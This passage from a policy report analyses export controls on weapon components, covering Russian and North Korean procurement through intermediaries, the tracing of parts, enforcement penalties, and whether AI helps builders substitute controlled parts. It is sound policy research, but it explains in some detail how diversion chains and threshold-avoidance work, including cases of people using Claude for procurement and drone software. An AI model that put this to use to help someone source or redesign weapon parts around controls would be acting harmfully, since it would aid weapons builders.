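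An added cost matters only if it is large compared with the cost of the weapon. Suppose foreign electronics normally make up a fifth of the cost of building a drone. A 50% premium on these parts would raise the drone's cost by 10%, so a fixed budget would buy about 9% fewer drones, which would hardly change the war. A 300% premium would raise the drone's cost by 60%, and the same budget would buy almost 40% fewer, sparing Ukraine a great many attacks.

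No published estimate shows where between those two cases Russia falls, or whether money limits its production at all. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which premium from the KSE figures is used. For electronics, the burden is probably nearer the lower of the two cases, because the 50% figure covers all suppliers and the 300% figure partly predates the war. It may be much heavier for machine tools, which are expensive and come mostly from China.

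Shkurenko concludes that the sanctions "work but could be more effective". That is fair for prices and direct sales but too generous for chips, because the controls were meant to deny Russia supplies and estimated imports rose. KSE, a Ukrainian institute that wants stronger controls, published the October figures even though they weakened its own earlier finding.

Russia's experience shows only how well the controls work as governments have enforced them. Some of the failure may come from weak enforcement, which governments could change. According to YAC News, the US export-control bureau has imposed six penalties on companies over exports to Russia since January 2025, totaling $5.6 million, while a single case over exports to China cost Applied Materials $252 million.

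Dependence on China could also become a weakness for Russia. In November 2026, China introduced new export controls on drone components that Russia uses, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). If China enforces them strictly, Russia will have far fewer alternative suppliers than it had in 2022.

### Does this apply to small groups?

Russia can get around controls in ways that a few people with an AI model and a limited budget can't, so they would find similar controls much harder to overcome. Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, helps import sanctioned goods. Many of its procurement officers have spent long periods abroad as diplomats or trade representatives, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *GRU involvement in importing dual-use goods*. A state can also pay inflated prices for years and order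 custom-built electronics from a foreign factory.

Buyers outside Russia would seldom face similar controls, because the restrictions since 2022 apply to goods for Russia. The premium Russia pays is therefore weak evidence of what a buyer elsewhere would pay.

The small group also has an advantage over Russia because it needs far fewer parts. President Zelensky said the 549 weapons that Russia launched on that October night contained 102,785 foreign components, or about 187 per weapon. Orders on that scale show up in trade statistics and attract sellers who know they can charge more. If one part in each drone costs an extra $300, a buyer making 10,000 drones pays an extra $3 million, while someone building a single drone pays an extra $300.

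The difference between types of goods also matters for small groups. A coalition of the world's largest economies could not keep mass-produced chips from Russia, which it was watching closely, so there is little reason to expect controls to stop an unnoticed group from buying a handful. Controls on machine tools are more promising because fewer companies make them and they cost much more. Unlike Russia, a small group that can't afford one or find a seller has no intelligence service to help it.

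## How do components reach barred users through intermediaries?

Most Western manufacturers no longer sell to Russia, so its weapons factories need someone else to buy the parts first. American and European components usually reach them through "a chain of three or four intermediaries" in other countries, according to Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, quoted by YAC News. The intermediaries include distributors, traders, freight companies and front companies that hide the real customer. Investigators can sometimes trace part of a chain back from the wreckage of a weapon.

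### How investigators trace a part

Conflict Armament Research's field teams photograph each component where they find it and copy its markings into a database. The markings usually identify the brand and may include a date code for the week or month of manufacture. The organisation then sends the manufacturer a trace request to learn who bought the component and when. It aims to find the point at which the component left authorised ownership.

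Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Industry cooperation in arms supply tracing* describes the tracing procedure as Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research explained it to a US advisory committee. The manufacturer gets photographs and has 28 days to answer. Investigators then summarise its answer, and it has another 28 days to comment on or correct the summary. Some manufacturers cooperate only if the distributor's name isn't published. Withholding the name probably gets more answers, but it often means outsiders can't check which company handled a part.

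If the manufacturer names a distributor, investigators ask the distributor the same question, then ask its customer. The trace ends at the first company that doesn't know or won't say. Conflict Armament Research's *A Case For Tracing* gives figures for 2015 to 2019, when most of the organization's work concerned weapons and ammunition. The organization sent 3,087 requests and received 1,238 replies, or 40%. About a quarter of the replies led to a request to the next party in the chain, so at most one request in ten advanced an investigation by a step. In 30% of attempted traces, the records no longer existed or were inaccessible, for example because the company had closed.

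Conflict Armament Research and Hayes don't give a response rate for the more than 1,500 requests about weapons recovered in Ukraine. The rate could be higher than 40%, since many of the manufacturers are large companies with modern records, but electronic parts are harder to trace than rifles. A counterfeit chip stops an investigation immediately, because the company named on it never made or sold it.

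Ukrainian authorities run their own traces. They record every component from Russia's jet-powered drones, and any serial numbers, according to NV's *Novel Russian jet-powered drones rely on Chinese, Taiwanese, U.S. components* (2026). Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's public database, *Components in the aggressor's weapon*, contained 4,876 components in June 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors have catalogued more than 16,000 components and sent 28 requests for legal assistance to foreign governments, YAC News reports. A government that agrees to help may be able to compel a distributor to disclose its records, which a research organisation can't do.

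### What happens after the first lawful sale

Diversion typically occurs after the manufacturer has sold the part, often at the distributor level. Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that the manufacturers it traced sold missile or drone parts directly to Russia after the invasion, or to Iran or North Korea. It has also found no evidence that they knew about the military use beforehand.

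Traces of hundreds of supply chains, for parts from many manufacturers, led to a handful of large distributors. A company that handles a large share of the world's electronic components will turn up in many traces even if it is as careful as its competitors, so the traces don't prove that these distributors are careless. To find out whether they are, investigators would need to compare each distributor's share of diverted parts with its share of all sales, and nobody has published those figures.

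The convergence is useful to investigators in either case, because one cooperative distributor can help with many traces. It is less useful for stopping a sale. The distributor deals with the customer, but Conflict Armament Research and Hayes observe that manufacturers often have information that would reveal a suspicious purchase, and that distributors typically don't have access to it.

Further along the chain, most intermediaries are local distributors and online retailers who sell parts for a profit and have no direct links to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. The exceptions, which are better known, include Glocom and Sahara Thunder. Glocom presented itself as a Malaysian company but was a front for a North Korean one, and UN experts concluded that it raised money for North Korea's main intelligence agency. The US Treasury sanctioned Sahara Thunder in April 2024 as a front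 company for Iran's defence ministry.

Investigators could be missing some links between procurement networks and governments. In February 2026 Germany arrested five men whom prosecutors accuse of sending about 16,000 shipments to Russia, with a total value of €30 million or more, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Arrests Five Over Sanctions-Busting Exports to Russia* (2026). At least 24 Russian arms companies received the goods. The main suspect ran a company in the northern port of Lübeck, and prosecutors presume that Russian state agencies were behind the network, according to Bluewin's *Germany Raid on suspected procurement network for Russia*.

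*Large-scale scheme to supply Russian defence industry uncovered in Germany* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reports that German foreign intelligence uncovered the scheme by getting into a Russian company's internal network. The average shipment was worth less than €1,900, too little to attract much attention at a border. A researcher tracing one component back to Lübeck might have found only a German trading company.

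The case also shows an old problem with free trade among allies, in that goods usually face no official check until they leave the EU. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes note that experts were already worried in the late 1990s about front companies inside allied free-trade areas.

Many of the chains traced since 2022 began in or passed through mainland China or Hong Kong, where forming a company is fairly easy. Conflict Armament Research has found no evidence that the authorities there knew about the transactions. ICIJ's *Hong Kong firms feed European tech to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that an advocacy group, the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, found that traders no government had sanctioned had helped hundreds of European-designed chips, sensors and connectors reach the battlefield. The group has an interest in such a finding, but the finding fits the pattern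 in the component traces.

### From a European factory to North Korean missiles

In 2024 investigators documented parts from the navigation systems of three North Korean ballistic missiles used against Ukraine. They examined one missile in March and two in September. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006, and Conflict Armament Research has found no sign that the country makes its own chips for these weapons.

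The investigators used markings on two components to trace them to a company in the EU, which they do not name. The company helped them establish that it had legally exported the components to a distributor in Hong Kong. One was made in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and each was shipped the following month.

The next company in the chain was a logistics provider in Hong Kong. The paperwork listed three wholesalers in China as the end users. One had taken part in China-North Korea trade shows since at least 2009, and the North Korean leader Kim Jong-il had reportedly visited that wholesaler in the mid-2000s. Another was listed as a customer for components documented in both March and September.

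The investigators traced the parts as far as the wholesalers. Their map shows the North Korean factory that built the missiles as the next point, but they don't document how the parts got there. The first wholesaler's history makes it an obvious suspect but doesn't prove that it supplied these parts. The second wholesaler's repeated appearance is also suggestive, although a company that buys a lot of components would appear more often by chance.

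The paperwork named wholesalers as the end users, which should have raised questions. A check on the first wholesaler might also have revealed its North Korean connections. But the European manufacturer was selling to the distributor, not to the wholesalers. The investigators knew which sale to examine only because they had found the part in a missile.

They were also fortunate that the records had survived. The older component was more than six years old when they found it, and the EU now requires exporters to keep records for only five. Many parts in North Korean missiles are newer. Conflict Armament Research's *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) reports that a large number of the foreign components in the first missile the group examined were less than three years old. North Korea was therefore still buying recently made foreign parts after more than 15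 years of UN sanctions.

### How KB Navis replaced its European supplier

KB Navis is a Russian company that makes a satellite-navigation unit found in several Russian missiles, including the Kh-59 and Kh-101. Trade records show that it stopped buying navigation equipment from a company in Europe immediately after the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. At the same time, its purchases of navigation equipment and microelectronics from a company in China rose significantly.

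Mainland China and Hong Kong already supplied a significant share of KB Navis's imports before 2022, and that share rose further in 2023 and 2024 as trade with other regions shrank. A company with established suppliers in two regions can keep operating if it loses those in one. The records are good evidence of where KB Navis went for parts, but not of how many it got or how good they were.

JSC Morion makes timing components for the Iskander, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles. The United States sanctioned it in October 2024, and the EU followed in February 2025. Trade data showed that Morion was still acquiring goods from Europe, North America and Asia through a company in China. As of September 2025, the United States had sanctioned that company but the EU had not, so a European exporter that checked only the EU's list would not have found it there.

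### Why manufacturers lose sight of their parts

The relay from another North Korean missile had no serial number, and its manufacturer could trace it only as far as the distributor. Suppose a factory makes 200,000 identical chips in a week and sells them to four distributors, each of which has 500 customers for that chip. The date code on a recovered chip identifies the week it was made, but that still leaves up to 2,000 possible buyers, any of whom may have resold it. A serial number would identify one buyer if the distributor had recorded which chip went to whom. Few distributors would do that voluntarily for a part that sells for a few cents.

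The Geran-4 drone that Ukraine shot down in August 2026 contained a small diode with markings from Vishay, a US company. Yurchenko reports that the diode's date code corresponds to the seventh week of 2026. Vishay replied that it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022. Both claims can be true, because a manufacturer can stop its own shipments without knowing what its customers' customers do with the parts.

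Investigators also recovered eight Lithuanian SIM cards from drones that Russia launched in 2025. Unlike an ordinary diode, every SIM card has a unique number that makes it traceable, and in this case the mobile operator and the year of activation could be identified.

Investigators can sometimes use production batches to trace how a component reached a barred user. In 2023, Conflict Armament Research found a Japanese component in a Shahed drone in Ukraine and traced it to the same batch as parts in drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. The manufacturer had sent the batch to a Hong Kong company in 2017, with an electronics firm in China as the supposed end user. The Hong Kong company was not under sanctions at the time, though it is now.

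### "Not controlled when sold"

Manufacturers often reply that a part was not controlled when they sold it. This is probably true in most cases, partly because the restrictions on Russia grew in stages.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026) shows how quickly lawful trade can become unlawful. Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company with nine employees, supplies machines for making the tops of drinks cans. It had sold spare parts to the same Russian business since at least 2015, at first under an American owner. On 24 February 2023 the United States added 322 tariff codes to its restrictions on Russia, including codes for some of the spare parts. The company made its first unlawful shipment 27 days later.

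The company had checked the Russian customer's name against official lists and found nothing, because the new restriction applied to the goods, whoever the customer was. It could less plausibly claim ignorance after December 2024, when its bank refused to process payments from Russia and mentioned the embargo. The company then shipped more parts through a Turkish firm and named that firm as the consumer in its documents, even though it knew the parts were for Russia.

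The electronics manufacturers' reply can be true even of a part made in 2026, if they sold it to a distributor in a third country. The reply is a good defence against a charge of illegal exporting, but it doesn't show whether the manufacturer asked its distributors where the parts were going. Some companies have restricted sales or taken other measures after receiving a trace request. According to JD Supra, the US government has also encouraged companies to check their customers against a public list of firms that have shipped priority goods to Russia.

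### Do fines and prosecutions deter sellers?

US fines for export violations have risen steeply, but very little of the money comes from cases about Russia. Kessler (2026), the head of the US export-control bureau (BIS), reported in written testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the bureau imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Since January 2025, it has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, two of which also involved China. The six total $5.6 million, less than 2% of the 2025 total alone.

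YAC News takes the $5.6 million from a law firm's tabulation and doesn't name the companies. Five penalties published since January 2025 total about $4.6 million, so they probably make up most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) or the press has reported the value of the goods in three of these cases. BIS fined Haas Automation, a machine tool maker, over spare parts that the agency valued at about $29,000. Andritz, an industrial supplier in Pennsylvania, paid a penalty for 36 unlicensed shipments, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fines US Industrial Supplier for Exports to Russia Without License* (2025).

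| Company | Goods | Value of goods | BIS penalty | Penalty relative to value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas Automation | Machine-tool parts for blacklisted companies in Russia and China | $29,254 | $1.5 million | About 51 times |
| Container Manufacturing | Spare parts for can-making machines | $264,721 | $1 million | Nearly 4 times |
| Andritz | Refiner plates | Over $3.1 million | Over $1.57 million | About half |

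Haas also paid the US Treasury about $1 million. The charges against it concerned sales through authorised distributors, and the sales involving Russia ended in November 2021, before the invasion. One of the other two penalties involved a business jet that its operators flew to Russia, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 03-Oct-2025* (2025), and the other involved a freight company in Virginia. None of the published accounts describes a part recovered from a Russian weapon.

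These companies were also relatively easy to catch, because they were in the United States or clearly connected to it and most left ordinary business records. The German network allegedly exported about $36 million of goods, more than six times the total of the six US fines. Russia's total trade in priority goods is worth billions of dollars. Much of that trade is outside American jurisdiction, so the comparison is a better measure of how far the fines reach than of how hard BIS is trying.

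In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), BIS's enforcement chief, told Congress that the maximum fine is too low to deter violators. It is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. However, the maximum applies to each violation, so Andritz could have faced a penalty of more than $13 million and Container Manufacturing one of more than $3.7 million. BIS settled both cases for far less. Container Manufacturing had cooperated fully, and BIS has a reason to be lenient if it wants companies to hand over their records.

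Whether a maximum fine deters a dealer depends on the size of the sale and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a dealer makes a 30% profit. On an illegal sale of $10,000, the profit is $3,000 and the maximum fine is $374,000, so the dealer can expect to lose money if the chance of a fine is above 0.8%. On a sale of $10 million, the profit is $3 million and the maximum fine is $20 million, so the dealer can expect to lose money only if the chance is above 15%. If the fine is only half the value of the goods, as it was for Andritz, the chance has to be above 60%.

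The existing maximum fine should therefore deter small sellers if they believe that BIS might catch them. Higher fines would matter more for large transactions. BIS has 299 enforcement posts, 25 of them abroad, and Kessler told Congress that its officials have more cases and leads than they can handle, so even a 0.8% chance of a fine is doubtful for a small sale of ordinary parts.

Prosecutors can threaten prison as well, but the freight company's case suggests that a warning alone doesn't always work. Federal agents visited Eleview International in March 2022 and explained the new controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Eleview International Inc., Oleg Nayandin, and Vitaliy Borisenko*. The owner assured them that the company did not ship items that needed a licence, but it kept sending goods to Russia through Turkey, Finland and Kazakhstan until June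 2023. The owner and an employee later reached plea agreements with prosecutors. The bureau suspended its own $125,000 penalty and three-year export ban on condition that they keep to the terms.

A Hong Kong trader with no assets in the United States has little to fear from an American fine. Against such companies, BIS relies mainly on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American goods. BIS added 143 names in March, September and October 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). The next additions came on 25 November 2026, when BIS listed seven companies that it accused of diverting advanced computing chips, not of supplying Russia.

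## Does AI make it easier to replace controlled parts?

Part substitution means replacing one component with another, or changing a design so it no longer needs the component. Engineers do it routinely because manufacturers discontinue parts or run out of stock. A weapons builder might do it to avoid a part that needs an export licence.

A builder can replace a controlled part in three main ways: get the same function from another supplier, change the design to use common parts, or write software that makes up for cheaper hardware. AI can help with the desk work in all three, but none of the six weapons cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 shows anyone using AI to replace a controlled part with a different one.

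| Kind of substitution | Documented | Inferred | Only feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function from another supplier | Russia has done it, with no sign that it needed AI; lawful users are developing AI tools to find parts and suppliers | AI shortens a weapons builder's search | AI finds an adequate replacement for any controlled part |
| Design changed to use common parts | Attack drones built mostly from unlisted parts; AI-assisted circuit designs that work in simulation | AI saves engineers time on a redesign | AI designs around every control with no loss of performance |
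| Software that makes up for cheaper hardware | AI-written flight software for ordinary computers | Better software reduces the need for specialised hardware | Software makes precision sensors unnecessary |

### Russian parts in a cruise missile

The Kh-69 cruise missile recovered near Kyiv is the most detailed published example of a weapon with many recently made Russian parts. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes sorted 466 of its components by year and place of manufacture. Russian companies made 29% of the components dated 2021, 90% of those dated 2023 and 94% of those dated 2024. Markings on the missile suggested that it was built between April and June 2024.

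The percentages that suggest a rapid switch to Russian parts describe only the components from each year. Slightly less than half of the whole sample was Russian. Russian parts from 2023 alone made up 45% of the sample, or about 210 components. If those were 90% of all the parts from 2023, only about 23 foreign parts dated from that year, and more than 200 other foreign parts must have been older.

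The factory may therefore have used up old foreign stock while receiving new parts from Russian suppliers. The high Russian share in 2023 would then show that few new foreign parts had arrived, but not that Russian parts had taken over the functions of foreign ones. Comparing the missile with a Kh-69 built before the invasion could settle the question, but Conflict Armament Research and Hayes don't do this. They documented three of these missiles but give a detailed breakdown for only one, so they can't show how typical it was.

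The Russian share also varied greatly between types of part. Investigators recovered 39 transistors of a common type from the missile's computer and thermal camera, and 30 of them (77%) were Russian. Of the 71 voltage converters, 20 (28%) were Russian and two were Belarusian. This may be because a converter is a small circuit and harder to make than a single transistor. The designers may also have chosen Russian transistors long before the invasion.

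Both parts are power electronics, so Russia appears able to replace some goods in that class but not others. The results for performance are also mixed, since Russian chips were inadequate for the Kinzhal missile but apparently good enough for the Iskander.

Nothing in the analysis of the Kh-69 suggests that AI played a part. Russia already had chip factories, weapons engineers and suppliers in China. A small group can't make its own transistors, but it can usually buy ordinary ones.

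### Finding another supplier

Companies with a broken machine often need a part that another firm has on a shelf. Bulloni, Felici and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Information Extraction and Retrieval for Industrial Spare Parts Pooling*, argue that the main obstacle is not a lack of parts but that companies can't easily see what their other sites and partners have in stock. They built a system that uses generative AI to let companies search those stocks as if they were a single warehouse.

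The US military has a similar problem with its own weapons. In May 2026 Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official in charge of keeping equipment ready for use, said his department was developing an AI tool to find suppliers for the parts it needed. Another tool already identified which shortages did most to keep equipment out of action. Kelleher also said the department did not have enough workers to fit the parts, and that new recruits could not easily replace a welder with 40 years' experience (Luckenbaugh, 2026, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*).

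Research on discontinued parts has mostly dealt with forecasting obsolescence. A good forecast gives a company time to stock up, but it doesn't identify a replacement. *Enhancing Obsolescence Forecasting with Deep Generative Data Augmentation* (2025) describes earlier uses of machine learning to predict which parts will become obsolete and to classify parts. *Zero-Shot Learning for Obsolescence Risk Forecasting* (2025) compares how well language models forecast obsolescence risk, including for electronic components.

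Judging by these projects, AI can probably shorten a search for parts. The projects are weak evidence that it can find a replacement for a controlled item, because their users want the part they already have or an approved equivalent. These users can also ask the manufacturer for help and say truthfully what the part is for.

In the closest weapons-related case, the Moscow procurement manager used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong. Using them would have changed how European-made goods reached Russia, but not the goods themselves.

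A second case comes from the cybersecurity part of Anthropic's report. A group that Anthropic associates with Russian espionage used AI throughout its operations against Ukrainian and European targets. It stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and worked out which hardware the system used and which suppliers its maker depended on. Such information could help someone copy a design, but Anthropic doesn't report that the group used it to replace a controlled part.

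The absence of a clear case doesn't show that nobody has tried. Someone avoiding an export licence may ask an AI model the same question an engineer would ask when their usual supplier is out of stock, so the request can look as ordinary as the Moscow manager's did.

### Designing around common parts

Weapons designers were already using common parts before AI could help them much, as the Shahed-type drones show. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes note that attack drones can now have many characteristics of long-range cruise missiles while falling partly or wholly outside the international control lists. They describe the drones Ukraine has used to damage Russian infrastructure as "little more than weaponised, long-range model aircraft".

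Common parts are cheap and easy to replace, which is reason enough to use them in a weapon that flies once, so the designers may not have chosen these parts to avoid export controls. Either way, a licence requirement for a high-performance part doesn't affect a builder who doesn't need it.

AI models have made some progress in choosing electronic parts, but they make serious mistakes on their own. In *From Natural Language to Real Schematics*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University in Beijing asked a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to design two ordinary voltage converters, each in a single attempt and without tools. They could verify only 4 of its 18 component choices against documents from manufacturers and distributors. For a circuit with an input of up to 36 volts, the model chose a capacitor rated for only 10 volts. Neither design worked in simulation.

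The researchers then combined the model with supplier data, engineering rules and circuit simulation. They could verify 70 of this system's 71 component choices, and both designs passed the simulated tests. This is a large improvement over a weak baseline, since the model on its own had no chance to check its work and its reasoning mode was off. Conventional software also did much of the calculation and checking in the combined system, so the language model accounts for only part of the improvement.

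Su and colleagues tested only two designs and did not report building either. Neither task involved replacing an unavailable component. Their system tended to choose parts with much higher ratings than the circuit required, which is a sensible way to avoid failures, but someone who wanted to avoid high-performance parts would need it to choose the lowest ratings that would work.

*HWE-Bench* (Qiu, Xiao and Pan, 2026), a larger test, gave six language models 300 circuit-board tasks taken from real projects, along with data sheets for the components. On average, the models passed 72% of the connection checks and 59% of the simulations, but even the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got only about 8% of the boards completely right. A single bad connection can destroy a board, so a builder would still need someone who could find the mistakes.

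Models have improved since that study, but more recent ones still have trouble meeting performance targets. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 11 combinations of AI models and agent software on 26 engineering tasks. Most of the tasks involved optical chip components that guide or filter light, and none was to design a high-energy laser.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced a physically valid design for all 16 open-ended tasks but met the performance targets on only two. The other ten tasks were to recreate devices from published papers. Every final design for these was valid, but no combination passed more than three. Three models tied for the best overall result, passing 5 of the 26 tasks (19%).

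These scores probably understate what an engineer could do with the same models, because the agents worked alone and for a limited time. When the researchers gave one of the weaker models four hours instead of two, along with more simulation runs, its valid designs rose from three to six out of 16. People might also miss some of the performance targets. Experts had made sure that each open-ended task had a valid solution, but producing a valid design is easier than meeting the targets.

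GPT-6 Astra cost about $37 per task, not counting simulation. At that price, an engineer could afford to try many designs on a computer and build only the best. This would save the most effort where simulations are accurate, as they often are for ordinary circuits. It would save much less where heat, vibration or manufacturing errors determine whether a part works.

### Making up for cheaper hardware

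Software can sometimes do work that would otherwise require a better component. For example, a navigation program may be able to correct some of a cheap sensor's errors. The group in northern Yemen had Claude write flight software for a mass-market computer, and the models in Anthropic's simulated drone tests had to work with a basic camera and simple motion sensors.

Both examples show AI getting useful work out of ordinary hardware, but neither shows that software replaced a controlled part. Anthropic doesn't say that the Yemen group wanted a more advanced computer and couldn't get one. The simulations didn't compare cheap sensors with expensive ones, so they can't show how much of the performance gap the software closed. A better test would be to fly the same route with a precise sensor, a cheap one, and a cheap one with improved software.

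Software also depends on what the hardware measures. It can combine or clean up a camera's data, but it can't reliably recover details that the camera never recorded. Later AI models may do better with the same pictures, but at some point the builder will need a better camera.

The UK controls software that upgrades frequency changers, which deals with part of this problem. Such a rule works best when a company sells the software, and is much harder to apply to code that a builder writes with an AI model and uses on equipment already in the country.

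### What a replacement costs

The best cost figures come from US defence programmes, which often have to replace parts that manufacturers no longer make. *New DMSMS Resolutions* (Mandelbaum and Patterson, 2022), a briefing from the non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses, lists average costs in 2022 dollars for several ways of replacing such parts.

| Way of replacing the part | Average cost |
|---|---|
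| Simple substitute | $14,418 |
| Complex substitute, which needs more engineering work | $29,126 |
| New manufacturer for the existing part | $301,967 |
| Redesign of the larger assembly that contains the part | $1,252,706 |
| Redesign of a complex item or replacement of the whole system | $11,792,758 |

A redesign of the assembly costs about 87 times as much as a simple substitute. Most of these average costs come from a 2013–2014 survey, and those for the new manufacturer are based on few data points and some engineering judgement.

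In an older study, *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Material Shortages Non-Recurring Engineering Cost Metric Update*, Shaw, Speyerer and Sandborn (2010) put the cost of a complex substitute, one of the middle categories, at $423,000, with a 90% confidence range of $122,000 to $724,000. That is more than ten times the later average, even before adjusting for inflation. The respondents had often put their cases in the wrong category, and the researchers had to rewrite the definitions. In both studies, a redesign costs far more than a simple substitute, but the exact amounts are unreliable.

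Shaw and colleagues also found that a normal substitute took an average of 25 weeks, a complex one 40 and a redesign of the larger assembly 64. Testing accounts for some of this time. Mandelbaum and Patterson say that even when a new manufacturer works from the original technical data, the programme must test the first item produced and check that it works in the complete system.

AI can speed up the design work much more easily than the physical tests. Suppose a 64-week redesign consists of 24 weeks of computer work and 40 weeks of building and testing prototypes. If AI halves the computer work, the project takes 52 weeks, 19% less. Even if AI did the computer work instantly, 40 weeks would remain. Neither study reports how the time is divided in practice. Better simulations might also shorten the 40 weeks by reducing the number of prototypes.

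An insurgent group or a lone builder wouldn't follow American military procedures, so replacing a part could cost them far less. They could fit a different part and fly the drone to see whether it crashed. Skipping the tests saves money at first but may lead to more failures later.

Suppose a factory makes 100 drones and 10% fail, which leaves 90 that work. If a poorer part raises the failure rate to 25%, the factory needs to make 120 drones to get the same 90. Russia could accept that for a cheap drone it makes in large numbers. Someone with a single drone can't make up for a failure by building 20 more, and may not discover the fault until the drone crashes.

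A factory can also spread the cost of a redesign over many drones. At the American average of about $1.25 million, a redesign adds $125 to each of 10,000 drones. A small group would have to spread that cost over a few weapons, so it has more reason to choose common parts from the start, as Matt Smith did. AI may help more with that first choice than with a later redesign, because the parts don't have to fit an existing system.

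Export controls still hinder a builder who has to switch to a worse part, lose a year or abandon part of a design. This weakens the argument that substitution makes control lists useless. The argument is much stronger for ordinary electronics, where an equally good part may be available from another supplier within days.

### Why performance thresholds are easier to avoid

If a builder changes a design so that a part below the control threshold is good enough, the list entry does not cover that part. The exporter can then lawfully sell it without a licence, unless another restriction applies.

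A control on end use can still apply to an unlisted component if the exporter knows the component is for a prohibited weapon, whether an engineer or an AI model chose it to avoid a list. Some of these rules are broad. According to Conflict Armament Research and Hayes, one US rule covers both listed and unlisted items for certain drones in 22 countries.

A common sensor that replaces a controlled part can still be illegal to export under an end-use rule. But an order for one may go through without anyone asking what it is for, so the export can be much less likely to attract attention.

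The Common High Priority List, a warning list without performance thresholds, falls somewhere between the two. An ordinary transistor and a high-performance one may have the same tariff code, so swapping one for the other may not take the order off the list.

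## Which actors and weapons can component controls constrain?

How easily a builder can replace or do without a controlled part depends on the builder and the weapon. Controls constrain builders most when they need scarce parts, have to bring them across a monitored border, and can't wait or pay extra. Most states can wait and pay extra. An armed group may get its scarce parts from a sponsor, and a small cell may not need any.

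### States need the most parts

States are exposed to component controls because they buy so many components that customs officers have many chances to notice something suspicious. Investigators have documented about 100 components per Shahed-type drone, so the 4,700 drones that Russia reportedly built in eight months of 2024 needed at least 470,000 components, most of them foreign.

Delay can also hurt a state. Conflict Armament Research and Hayes describe a Kh-101 cruise missile that investigators examined in Ukraine two months after Russia made it. One missile is weak evidence that Russia fires missiles about as fast as it builds them, but if it does, late deliveries of parts would soon reduce its attacks.

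Even so, states can usually absorb the cost. Russia paid more and turned to China, and Iran has kept building missiles and drones through about 20 years of changing restrictions. A government can fund a weapons programme for decades and build factories for some of the parts it can't import. It also already has engineers, so AI mostly saves them time.

### The Houthis and their sponsor

The Houthis, an armed movement that governs north-western Yemen, get weapons and training from Iran. In 2014 their most advanced weapons were anti-tank missiles. By 2025 they had fired missiles and drones at targets up to 2,600 km away. The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* draws on about 150 interviews and a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 seizures to explain this change.

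In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the seized items were materials for making weapons, not complete weapons. China's share of seized items rose from 5% between 2015 and 2018 to 35% between 2021 and 2025, while Iran's fell from 37.5% to 21%. These figures cover only what the authorities caught, and a crate of Chinese electronics may be easier to find than an Iranian missile part.

The parts inside the weapons come from many more countries. Conflict Armament Research examined more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025 (*Analysing Houthi Missile Components*). Only 5% came from Iran, and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories (AlTaher, 2026, *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*). An Iranian missile can contain many foreign electronics, so this is compatible with the Century Foundation's 21%.

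Some of the components were less than two years old, so the buyers were still finding new supplies. The Jerusalem Post reported that one seizure in June 2025 contained parts for at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile. Labels on the parts showed which system they belonged to, and the missile names were Iranian. The Houthis were evidently assembling weapons that someone else had designed and packed.

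A sponsor and the group it supports can draw on the same supply. A batch of Japanese components went to Hong Kong in 2017, and parts from it ended up in a Shahed in Ukraine and in drones used against Saudi Arabia, which UN investigators for Yemen examined. Refusing that sale might have hindered both weapons programmes. But the first known drone attack with these parts came two years after the shipment, and by then a new export control could not have recovered the rest of the batch.

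The Houthis depend on Iran much more for missiles than for drones. The Century Foundation found that they make missile bodies, fuel and explosives themselves, but rely on Iran for designs, guidance systems and motors. A licence requirement does little to keep motors from the Houthis, because the Iranian government wants them to have them. Navies and Yemeni forces therefore have to intercept the motors. Over the whole war, these forces have captured five motors for ballistic missiles, all in one shipment in January 2024, while the Houthis have fired hundreds of these missiles.

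When authorities close one route, the Houthis and their suppliers usually switch to another. Closing a route can still help if it diverts cargo to a port where it can be seized. In 2025, after the United States designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation and Israel bombed Red Sea ports, many shipping companies redirected containers to Aden, which the Yemeni government controls. Between July and October, security services there stopped dozens of shipments, including one of 44 containers. The cargo included drone parts, as well as precision lathes that could have produced weapon parts for years.

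Other cargo was getting through. In June 2025 Yemeni forces stopped a boat from Djibouti carrying an estimated 750 tons of weapons, components and chemicals. Officials said the crew reported making the same journey 12 times in the previous 18 months. Khabar Agency's *Yemeni Security Forces Intercept Drone Components Bound for Houthi Militia* (2026) reports that Yemeni forces intercepted another shipment of drone components in November 2026.

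Iran and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah have also sent advisers to Yemen and trained Houthi members abroad. AI could take over some of that training, as Claude took over software work for the group in northern Yemen. An armed group might then depend less on its sponsor's engineers but would still need the motors.

### Small cells and the local shop

A small cell may need only one drone. *The ungoverned sky*, a policy brief from the Lowy Institute in Australia (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), describes several recent plots. In 2023 British authorities arrested a PhD student for using a 3D printer to build attack drones for Islamic State. The next year, US authorities stopped separate drone plots against a Pride parade in Phoenix and a power station in Nashville.

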